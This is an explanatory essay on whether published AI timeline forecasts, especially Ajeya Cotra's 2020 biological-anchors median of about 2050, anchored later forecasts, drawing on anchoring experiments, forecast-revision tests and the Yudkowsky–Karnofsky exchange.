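# Anchoring of AI timeline forecasts on earlier published medians

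## What anchoring is and how it could be detected in AI forecasts

Anchoring is the tendency of people who have seen a number to give estimates closer to it than the information in it justifies. Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are open to anchoring because two dates were published early. Ajeya Cotra (2022) recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that the draft report she posted in September 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. She defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. The other date came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. It opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) in January 2020, and the early combined answer from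 about 20 forecasters was also about 2050, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). Many people have since published their own dates, and they may have started from 2050 and adjusted instead of working the dates out afresh.

Even an exact match between two forecast years is weak evidence of copying, as the two early figures show. The Metaculus question concerns a single system that can, among other things, solve the mathematics part of the SAT from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Such a system could exist without changing the world much. The Metaculus crowd also gave its date months before Cotra posted her report, so it can hardly have taken the year from her.

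### What a median date leaves out

A median date is the year by which a forecaster gives a 50% probability that the event has happened, not the year in which the forecaster expects it. The median alone gives little information about how the rest of the probability is spread. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten that reviews Cotra's report, gives more of the distribution: a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A forecast summarized as "about 2050" therefore included a one-in-ten chance of arrival within roughly a decade and about a one-in-five chance of no arrival this century.

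Forecasters known for early dates have wide distributions too. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reproduced Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had 2028 as his most likely year and 2030 as his median, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own median was 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100 years, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks most people who hear "4 years" understand something like "between 3 and 5 years".

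Anchoring is harder to detect when a forecast's probability distribution is wide, because a small change of mind can then move the median by several years. Cotra gave about 15% by 2036. If the probability then climbs to 50% by 2052, it rises by a little over two percentage points a year, so moving five points from later years to earlier ones makes the median about two years earlier. Cotra also wrote that her subjective probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" while she worked on the report. A gap of two or three years between two medians, or between two versions of one person's median, is therefore too small to support a conclusion about where either came from.

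### Anchoring and the processes that resemble it

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. Subjects judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

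A second experiment in the same article is closer to what happens when a forecaster revises an old forecast. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students, who had been given no starting number, multiplied the first few terms, extrapolated from the result, and stopped too soon. A forecaster's own earlier date could serve as an anchor in the same way.

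The wheel experiment was easy to interpret because the wheel's number held no information about Africa, so any pull towards it was a mistake. But somebody spent a long time on a published median for transformative AI, and a sensible reader may well move towards it. Forecasts also end up close together for several other reasons.

Deference means knowingly giving weight to another person's forecast because you think that person is well informed. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of the people who report AI dates had formed independent views, and that everyone else's knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". One of his examples of honest reporting is a person who defers to Cotra because she "seems to have thought the most about it". A commenter on the post, drawing on the Effective Altruism Forum's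 entry on deference, added that someone who adopts an argument because they find it persuasive is not deferring. In that usage, deference covers only the weight a person gives to who holds a belief.

An inherited input is a parameter or assumption that a forecaster takes unchanged from an earlier model. A forecast's final date reveals little about which inputs were inherited. In another of Clarke's examples, a person spends half an hour putting their own numbers into the framework of Cotra's report and gets a median of 2030, twenty years earlier than Cotra's, even though the structure that produced it is entirely hers.

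Forecasters can arrive at similar dates without copying one another because they see the same facts or trends, much as a fall in the exchange rate leads economists who have never met to raise their inflation forecasts in the same week. Cotra worked on her draft from roughly May 2019 to July 2020, starting three months after the release of the language model GPT-2 and ending a month after that of GPT-3. Anyone else forecasting AI in those months could see the same releases.

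Re-derivation means reaching a date from one's own model, inputs or evidence without starting from an earlier date. The table distinguishes these processes by what would have happened if the well-known median had been 2070 instead of 2050, with the state of AI unchanged.

| Process | What the forecaster does | Effect of a published median of 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Starts from the number and moves too little | A later forecast, by more than the number's information warrants |
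| Deference | Gives the number weight on purpose | A later forecast, by an amount the forecaster chose |
| Inherited input | Takes over part of the earlier model | A later forecast only if the borrowed part produced the later date |
| Shared evidence | Reads the same facts as other people | None |
| Re-derivation | Builds the date from their own materials | None |

Forecasters mix these approaches. A person can re-estimate three parameters, borrow a fourth, compare the result with a respected colleague's view, and adjust it slightly.

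### The arithmetic of partial adjustment

Partial adjustment means moving from an old or borrowed figure towards what new evidence implies, but stopping short. A simple formula describes it:

F = A + k(E − A)

Here A is the old figure, E is the date the evidence implies, and k is the share of the gap between them that the forecaster closes (0 for no movement, 1 for moving all the way to E). If A is 2050, E is 2030, and the forecaster closes half the gap, the forecast is F = 2050 + 0.5 × (2030 − 2050) = 2040.

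Now suppose a second forecaster has never heard of the 2050 forecast, builds a model from scratch and gets 2040. The two forecasters' published records are identical. An outside observer knows the anchor (A) and the new forecast (F) but not the date the evidence supports (E) or the fraction of the gap closed (k), and one equation can't determine both unknowns. A single revision therefore can't show whether a forecaster anchored. A revision from 2050 to 2040 is consistent with evidence for 2040 taken at full strength, evidence for 2035 with two-thirds of the gap closed, or evidence for 2030 with half of it closed.

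Deference to an earlier forecast makes anchoring harder to detect, because the same formula describes both. It can be rewritten as F = (1 − k)A + kE, which makes the forecast F a weighted average of the old date A and the new date E. Suppose E reflects only the forecaster's own evidence, and the forecaster considers the report's estimate independent of that evidence and about as reliable. Then equal weights are correct, and 2040 is the right answer. To diagnose anchoring, E must therefore include whatever real information the old figure carries. Anchoring is the remaining pull toward that figure, and measuring it requires judging how informative the old figure was, which forecasters disagree about.

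### Evidence that could tell them apart

The most informative test would randomize which number each forecaster sees. The number then cannot be a sign of anything else about the forecaster, so k can be calculated. In the wheel experiment, the starting numbers were 55 points apart and the median answers were 20 points apart. If both groups had the same underlying belief and adjusted by the same share k, then 1 − k = 20/55, so k is about 0.64 and the subjects would have answered about 34% without the wheel. To test AI forecasts this way, researchers would show some forecasters 2035 and others 2070, tell them the year was random, and compare their medians.

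A commenter on Clarke's post proposed a related experiment on deference, in which people give their probability of a claim, see the probability given by an expert or a layperson, and then give their own again. As a benchmark, the commenter suggested that people with no earlier evidence on the claim multiply their own odds by the other person's. Someone at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) who hears 80% (4 to 1) should end at 50%. There is no known controlled experiment of either design on AI timelines.

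The closest substitute is to compare forecasters who were exposed to an earlier median with forecasters who were not. The comparison can be between people who read Cotra's report and people who did not, or between forecasts made before and after September 2020. Both comparisons are confounded, because people who read a long technical report on AI timelines differ from others in what they know and whom they talk to, and new AI systems also appeared in the months after September 2020. Finding no difference between people who had seen Cotra's median and people who had not would still be informative, because it would suggest that the median had little effect on their forecasts.

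When forecasters publish their models, readers can check which inputs they re-estimated. If a later model changes one input and keeps the others, its date still depends partly on the earlier estimates, however far it has moved. This dependence doesn't prove bias, because a modeller may have examined an old parameter and found nothing better. The published table would look the same if they had never examined it.

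Forecasters' descriptions of their own reasoning are also evidence. A statement such as "I began with the report's median and moved it earlier" is good evidence of a starting point, because the writer has little reason to invent it. A claim of independence is weaker evidence. One commenter on Clarke's post warned that people who hear a date together with technical reasons for it may believe they are updating on the reasons when they are really using them as excuses to defer. Another forecaster, replying to Ord, gave probabilities close to a non-deferring view to avoid adding to a cascade of deference, but admitted that the deferring and non-deferring views were hard to separate after so many conversations with other people. Because deference is deliberate and anchoring need not be, self-reports are better evidence of deference than of anchoring.

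The remaining test, from the economist William Nordhaus, needs only a series of forecasts of the same event. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available at the time. His weaker, testable version counts only past forecasts as information. A forecaster who has used everything known today will change the forecast only in response to news, which is unpredictable by definition, so each revision should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

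Partial adjustment breaks this rule by making revisions predictable. If the forecaster closes half the gap each time and E stays at 2030, the forecasts run 2050, 2040, 2035, 2032.5. The revisions are 10, 5 and 2.5 years, all in the same direction and each half the size of the last, so anyone who saw the first could have predicted the second. The pattern also holds when E moves, provided its movements are unpredictable: each revision then equals (1 − k) times the previous one, plus k times the latest change in E. Estimating k from a single revision requires knowing E, but with a long series, regressing each revision on the previous one would estimate 1 − k without it.

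Economic forecasters often fail the test. Nordhaus found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts. In *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 adjustments to the forecasts of four major forecasters and to their consensus between 1978 and 1982. They too found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and avoided large changes, and they raised the possibility that forecasters drift towards the consensus. None of these forecasts was about AI, but the findings make it reasonable to look for slow revision among AI forecasters. The test cannot show whether forecasters revise slowly because they are cautious about their reputations, slow to read the news or attached to an old number.

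### Where the revision test misleads

The rule that revisions should be unpredictable holds exactly for the probability of a fixed claim, such as "transformative AI will arrive by 2050". Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Mathematicians call a sequence of probabilities with this property a martingale. Joe Carlsmith applied the idea to AI risk in a 2023 essay. He wrote that people who become much more worried each time a new model impresses them may be reasonable if the progress surprised them, but that a good Bayesian should not expect to move in a particular direction.

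A median date does not follow the rule. Suppose a forecaster believes that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived. If that chance is about 2.28%, the median wait is 30 years, since 0.9772^30 is about 0.5. In 2020 the forecaster's median date is 2050. If 2021 arrives without transformative AI, the median wait is still 30 years, so the median date moves to 2051.

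| Year reached without the event | Median date | Probability of arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | 50.0% |
| 2021 | 2051 | 48.8% |
| 2026 | 2056 | 42.6% |
| 2030 | 2060 | 37.0% |

The only thing this forecaster has learned about AI is that it has not arrived, and the forecaster has made no error. But the median still moves later by a year every year, so the revisions are perfectly predictable.

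The probability in the last column also falls steadily, but this is consistent with the martingale rule. In 2020 the forecaster sees a 2.28% chance that the event happens within the year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 97.72% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 48.8%. The weighted average is 50%. The median doesn't follow the same rule. Arrival within the year would move it to about 2021 and non-arrival would move it to 2051, for a weighted average of about 2050.3. Even after counting the chance of arrival, the median is expected to move later by roughly a third of a year per year.

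*Somewhat against "just update all the way"*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes the same asymmetry for a person who believes that either an AI catastrophe will occur or somebody will solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Every year without a solution raises the probability of catastrophe a little, and a proven solution would cut it sharply, so a rational person would most often record a slow climb that never reverses. Records of AI forecasts all have this character because the forecast event has not yet happened, so none of them contains the large corrective jump.

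A forecaster who gives a median of 2050 in both 2020 and 2026 may have changed their mind substantially, even though the unchanged date looks like anchoring. The median wait has fallen from 30 years to 24, and on the constant-hazard model the yearly chance has risen from about 2.28% to about 2.85%. A forecaster whose median moves earlier, as many have, has taken in enough news to more than offset the passage of time. Anyone testing revisions for anchoring therefore needs to correct them for elapsed time first. The size of the correction depends on the shape of the forecaster's distribution, which a single published year does not show.

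The test also needs many series. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, use a version for probabilities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a rational forecaster, movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty. Going from 50% to 90% in one jump gives a movement of 0.16 and a reduction of 0.25 − 0.09, also 0.16. Making the same change in eight steps of five points gives a movement of only 0.02, as sluggish updating would. Because the equality holds only on average, a single rational stream can depart widely from it, so the method compares the two quantities over a whole set of belief streams.

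In a Bank of England study, *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003) examined monthly surveys of around 70 fund managers who forecast British inflation for seven fixed dates, typically 23 times for each. Efficient forecasts should approach the outcome along a "spiky" path, and inefficient ones along a smooth path. In six of the seven cases the average forecast was systematically above the outcome. Bakhshi and colleagues did not treat a one-sided error in any single case as evidence against rationality, because one late shock can make every forecast for that date wrong in the same direction. When they pooled the revisions, most versions of their test rejected rational forecasting, but the version that allowed for the same news affecting several forecasts at once did not. They considered even seven outcomes a very small sample. Clements (1997),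 in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, had recommended pooling across events because a few forecasts of one event make a weak test.

Transformative AI is a single event with no agreed outcome yet, and most forecasters have publicly revised their dates only a few times. Chance alone can produce trends in records that short. If each of four revisions is equally likely to go either way, all four will point in the same direction one time in eight. Adding more forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they all see the same news. If ten people move their dates earlier in the week a surprising new model comes out, their revisions are closer to one observation than to ten. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that a trend could also come from a run of real news that happens to point one way, or from an error that is the reverse of anchoring. Someone who hears one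 acquaintance after another announce the same new belief may treat each announcement as fresh evidence, even though all of them go back to one source. That person's forecasts will also trend, but they will overshoot.

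## The 2020 biological anchors report and its median of 2050

Cotra's model estimates, for each future year, the probability that some AI project could afford enough computation to train a transformative system, rather than directly predicting when such a system will arrive. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She then forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how quickly cheaper hardware and larger budgets would make it affordable. Several of these steps depended on her judgement, so earlier forecasts could have influenced her date.

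### From brains to a date

Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Nobody knew how much computation training a transformative model would take, so Cotra looked to biology for reference points. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists four underlying hypotheses, all of which depend on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs per second.

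The evolution hypothesis is based on all the computation that animal brains performed over evolutionary history, and the lifetime hypothesis on what one brain performs over a human life. Another hypothesis assumes a neural network with the computing power of a brain, trained with current methods, and the last is based on the amount of information in the human genome. Cotra split the neural-network hypothesis into three versions, for six anchors in all. The versions differ in how much activity counts as one training example: seconds, hours to weeks, or years. A year has about 30 million seconds, so the choice can change the training requirement by a factor of tens of millions.

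Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90%, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. She kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. The weighted mixture is a probability distribution over the computation needed in 2020 and covers many powers of ten.

The model then compares two quantities in each year:

Affordable computation = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

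Needed computation = 2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic progress since 2020

The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution at or below the amount of computation affordable that year. For example, Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025, and by 2022 she expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP in 2025. That run would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 40,000 times what GPT-3 used. Any requirement in the 2020 distribution below that level would be affordable in 2025 even without better algorithms.

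| Input | Cotra's forecast | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price | The price of computation halves every 2.5 years from 2025 | Recent and older price trends, plus an allowance for specialised chips and new technologies |
| Spending | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 to 2.5 years at first | What AI companies could afford and would have reason to spend |
| Algorithmic progress | The computation needed halves every 2 to 3.5 years | Two earlier papers, adjusted towards slower progress |

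To forecast spending, Cotra worked backwards from a project's total budget. She supposed that by 2040 a company might spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build a transformative model, and that the final training run would take between a tenth and a half of the total, which suggested about $100 billion for the run. For the longer term, she used the Manhattan and Apollo projects to estimate a ceiling of about 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

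With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the model gives a probability of about 8% that the computation is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability passes 50% shortly after 2050. Cotra also gave about 2050 as her overall median for transformative AI, which is a different event from the computation becoming affordable. In passages that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), she expected the model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI in the very near term, when a project might have the computing power but lack the data or the testing. She expected it to underestimate the probability for dates as late as 2075, because by then somebody would probably have found an entirely different route.

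### Was Cotra's own figure anchored?

Cotra described her estimate of algorithmic progress in the language of anchoring, in a passage that Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reprinted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than the 2012 model AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. An older paper, which Cotra knew through a colleague's summary, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months across six fields of computing. She took these figures as "anchoring points" and adjusted them upward, to between 2 and 3.5 years.

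She shaded partly because both papers covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks, which many researchers could work on directly. She reasoned that nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so nobody could directly reduce the computation needed to train one, and that progress might require separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She also wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to shade, and that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of the model.

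Even at the fast end of her range, her adjustment meant that training a transformative model in 2050 would take about 180 times as much compute as the published rate implied. Over 30 years, the requirement falls by a factor of about 6 million if it halves every 16 months, about 33,000 if it halves every two years, and about 1,000 if it halves every three years.

But Cotra's adjustment to the published halving time is poor evidence that anchoring made her date too late. A forecaster who anchors on a 16-month halving time stays too close to 16 months, and so expects algorithms to improve quickly and AI to arrive early. Cotra moved a long way from the published figure, towards slower progress. Later estimates for frontier models put progress well above even the published rate, so she adjusted in the wrong direction. If she had used 16 months, this input would have been more accurate and her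 date would have been earlier.

Anchoring is harder to rule out in the last step, where Cotra turned the model's output into a forecast of when transformative AI would be developed. She thought the output might be too late, since developers could find a cheaper route than the one she had modelled, or too early, for reasons such as missing data. In the passages Karnofsky quoted, she was unsure which consideration was stronger and read the output as "a rough central estimate". She admitted to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations". In effect she let two corrections of unknown size cancel out, and someone who already found mid-century plausible would have had little reason to adjust the number either way.

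Surveys during the 2010s had already produced expert medians around mid-century for human-level AI, which is a different event from the one Cotra forecast but was often discussed alongside it. Cotra later recalled that other prominent ways of analysing timelines "didn't do much to push back" on her result. Such agreement can reflect shared evidence, but it can also make a modeller less likely to look for mistakes. Most people would have rechecked their inputs after a result of 2030 or 2090. The surveys could have influenced her median in this way even though none of the model's inputs is an arrival date. Earlier drafts of the model might show whether she revised it more after surprising results, which can't be determined from the finished version.

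### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a direct accusation of this sort in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he argues with forecasters from several decades. One character is called OpenPhil, but Yudkowsky wrote its lines, so they are not evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought.

Yudkowsky began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* put the brain's computing power at about 10^13 operations per second and projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on the hardware available, on how much researchers know about building minds, and on how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a trend that anyone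 can plot. Measuring the brain doesn't supply the other two, because AI systems use computation differently from brains. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts.

He had two complaints about the figure of 2050 itself. The first was that it exactly fitted a generalisation he credited to the writer Charles Platt, that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. The second was that the model contained loosely constrained inputs, particularly algorithmic progress. He called these the "tunable underdetermined parameters" that had let the model reach "the psychologically overdetermined final figure of '30 years'". In anchoring terms, he was claiming that thirty years was the anchor and that the inputs had been adjusted to fit it.

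Yudkowsky also worried that presenting many alternative calculations would give the report more authority than it deserved, and he thought readers should discard the model "so it doesn't exert an undue influence on your actual thinking". Another of his characters, Humbali, insists that anyone unsure of their own view should move it towards 2050 as the natural default. Yudkowsky had met a person who was puzzled that he had not moved his own estimate that way. He replied that reading the report had not influenced his estimate at all. He declined to name a year, but conceded that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

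Platt's law does not fit even the examples in the essay very well:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as Yudkowsky reads him | 1988 | About 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec, as a commenter reads him | 1988 | 2028 | 40 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Within thirty years | 30 |
| Yudkowsky, as a teenager | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2001 | 2023 | 22 |

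Kurzweil's date is for a $1,000 computer that matches the brain's processing power, which is a less demanding milestone than the others. The second reading of Moravec comes from commenters on Yudkowsky's essay, who found that Moravec wrote of human equivalence in forty years in *Mind Children*. Only Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist, gave exactly thirty years. Yudkowsky guessed that Vinge had picked the number as a joking reference to Platt, and thought Vinge was more serious when he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

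A true thirty-year pattern would not prove anchoring either, because a forecaster who assumes the same chance of arrival every year will always give a median the same number of years ahead. The model itself does not always lead to thirty years, because its answer changes with its inputs. When a later analyst put measured growth rates into a successor of Cotra's model, the result was about 2030, only five years ahead.

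The same result supports Yudkowsky's complaint about tunable inputs. A model whose date can move by two decades when its growth rates change can produce almost any date its user finds reasonable, and Cotra's shading moved her date toward thirty years away. But the reasons she gave were about algorithms, not dates, and there is no sign that she tried several halving times and kept the one that gave 2050. Yudkowsky offered no evidence that she did, and inferred the tuning from the match between her result and Platt's number.

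Yudkowsky's check of the assumed rate of algorithmic progress against history was stronger evidence. If the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. Researchers using only 2006 techniques should then have been able to reproduce any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. He had identified the input that later measurements would correct most, though he wanted to abandon the model rather than repair it.

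### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky replied later that month and, on Platt's law, pointed to past forecasts collected by another commenter, Matthew Barnett. Barnett thought the law held up fairly well for a half-joking rule. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought a trend line through the data would have predicted that Cotra's date would be more than thirty years away. He also noted that people who used the report reached different medians. His own was about 2060, forty years after the report, and he knew several people who had used its analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less.

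This variety is evidence that the framework doesn't force its users towards a forecast of thirty years. It is weaker evidence that they didn't anchor on 2050, because someone who would otherwise have said 2028 could have moved several years towards Cotra's date and still have a median within 15 years.

Karnofsky thought it would have been fairer to object that "a few decades" has sounded reasonable for a long time and so deserves suspicion. He replied that it had also been a good forecast. If transformative AI arrives around 2060, someone who predicted in 1988 that it would arrive between 2010 and 2020 did well by the standards of such long-range predictions, and if it arrives earlier, that person did even better. The argument depends on when transformative AI arrives, which hasn't happened yet, and Karnofsky took the date from his own forecast. He could fairly use Yudkowsky's earlier expectations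 against him in the same way, but neither set of expectations could settle whether the method worked.

His main reply was that Yudkowsky had misread the method's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he agreed that transformative AI would almost certainly not come from the brute-force training that Cotra had modelled. He found the calculation useful because it showed when even a very wasteful route would become affordable. By then somebody would probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one, so he treated the date as a soft upper limit. He contrasted this with a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature and produce a best guess. By contrast, a reviewer of Cotra's announcement had praised her framework as the equivalent in AI forecasting of "actual climate models".

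Karnofsky gave his own probabilities along with the range he could sympathise with:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

These bounds are very loose. A person at the top of the first range has a median of 2036, and a person at the bottom of the last has a median after 2100. The bounds don't favour 2050 over other years between those medians, so anyone who accepts the bounding interpretation has no reason to move towards 2050 from elsewhere in the range. Karnofsky said something similar in the reply. He wrote that the report gave no positive argument for changing the mind of someone who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors. On that point he sided with Yudkowsky against Humbali.

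The bounding interpretation fits the report only partly. Cotra wrote that the possibility of cheaper routes should make her probabilities underestimates, which supports Karnofsky. But she treated the output as a central estimate, which is much closer to pinpointing. Karnofsky's own median was later, at 2060. He explained that "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" meant a probability of 60 to 65% to him on most topics, but that he had lowered it to 50% for transformative AI by 2060 because such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. He saw the method as a way of moving people away from the common intuition that transformative AI is nowhere near. This is an openly partial adjustment that starts from that intuition rather than from Cotra's date.

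Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about whether the wasteful route would work at all. If it would not, the calculation gives no upper limit. Yudkowsky suspected that a model with GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that architecture, with decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. Alexander's 2026 retrospective supports Karnofsky here, because most progress since 2020 had come from more computation and no new paradigm had overturned the measurements. It supports Yudkowsky on dates, since serious discussion had moved to a range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Part of that range lies outside Karnofsky's bounds, because a median before 2036 means a probability above 50% by 2036. But he set those bounds in 2021, and a forecaster who has seen five more years of progress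 may reasonably go beyond them.

### How a distribution became "2050"

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that announced the report, Cotra asked people not to spread the key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. She wrote that her estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not yet fully incorporated the feedback she had received. The draft came with a working model and a forecasting tool, Elicit, that displayed other people's estimates for various inputs.

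The report's date was much easier to repeat than its model. Karnofsky's introduction for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), describes the reports it summarises as focused almost entirely on "one number: the year by which transformative AI will be developed". Retellings also changed the event being forecast. Cotra's model was about the affordability of training, but the first Astral Codex Ten review called the report one on when "human-level AI would arrive", and Alexander's retrospective gives the report's headline prediction as an AGI timeline centred on the 2050s. Readers of these versions would not have known that the number began as a statement about the cost of computation.

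Yudkowsky's essay mentions the "very wide credible intervals" on both sides of the median, but his argument from Platt's law uses only the median. Years later, in an online dispute over how he had characterised Open Philanthropy's position, a commenter objected to calling a median estimate a "doctrine": "I wrote a report, you posted your timeline, they have a doctrine." The commenter compared the forecast to the life expectancy of an American woman aged 52 in 1990. The median for such women was about 30 more years, and about 5% would die by the age of 67, but nobody, the commenter argued, would call this an insurance company's "doctrine of death in 2020". The commenter also pointed out that the model's most likely years for affordability were 2038 to 2045, at just over 2% each, all before the 2050 median.

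Another participant, who disclosed a friendship with Cotra, argued that comparing medians exaggerates disagreements about timelines. The participant guessed that some people who expected AI much sooner might have said 40% by 2036, where Cotra had said 15%. If AI does arrive by 2036, those people will have given that outcome less than three times the probability she did. That is a real advantage, but much smaller than comparing "2050" with "the early 2030s" suggests.

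Cotra's distribution was too narrow in one respect. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher whose critique Alexander quotes, observed that the model used single values for inputs such as the halving time of hardware prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. Its spread came mostly from uncertainty about how much computation a transformative model needs, and it allowed almost nothing for the chance that the growth rates were wrong. As a result, it gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that Alexander considered the current median in 2026. Readers who remembered the full distribution would have been better informed than those who remembered only "2050", but they too would have thought arrival around 2030 unlikely.

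## How Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project revised their own forecasts

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and published her reasons. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have revised their dates many times since 2024, usually with a stated reason. An outsider can use these reasons to estimate how far each forecast should have moved. If the estimated move is much larger than the actual one, the forecaster may have been anchored on the old number.

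### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Cotra brought her whole distribution forward, but not by the same number of years at every point:

| Probability of transformative AI | Year given in 2020 | Year given in 2022 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | About 2064 | 2050 | 14 |

Her probability of arrival by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. She measured that change by comparing odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

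(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) = 0.538/0.176 = 3.05

In Bayesian terms, Cotra's revision implies that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her change from 50% to 60% for 2050 implies a ratio of only 1.5.

The 20 extra points before 2036 came equally from 2036 to 2050, which fell from 35% to 25%, and from the years after 2050, which fell from 50% to 40%. Readers found the resulting curve odd. One calculated that it gave 3.75% a year from 2036 to 2040 but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Another pointed out that it put 10% before 2026 but only 5% on the next four years. One reply was that the drop in the 2040s made sense because spending on training was rising quickly from a low base and couldn't keep doing so, which would make each later year less likely to bring a breakthrough. Cotra expected the numbers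 to be volatile.

Cotra's most important reason for revising her forecast was that she now thought a less capable model could bring about transformative AI. Her definition of transformative AI stayed the same. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research, because the resulting systems would quickly help to build the rest. She gave the example of a field that needs ten more years of work to produce an AI scientist, which would need only one year if AI systems doing the research sped it up tenfold.

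The lower bar also changed her view of training. She had expected a transformative model to need practice at learning difficult new skills, with each training example lasting as long as a person would take to learn the skill, and this had raised her estimate of example length to several hours. She had since seen little evidence that the compute needed for such practice was falling. But she now thought that the first systems to speed up AI research could do without it, so she gave more weight to short examples. She also gave separate weight to the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to the size of a brain, with examples of about one second.

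Cotra also revised her forecast to account for feedback from AI progress. The 2020 report had extended the trends in hardware and algorithms at steady rates. Carl Shulman, a researcher she thanked for the point, had argued that profitable AI products would attract more research money and that AI systems might do part of the research themselves, both of which would make progress faster than the old trends. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, the product of three separate errors (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5).

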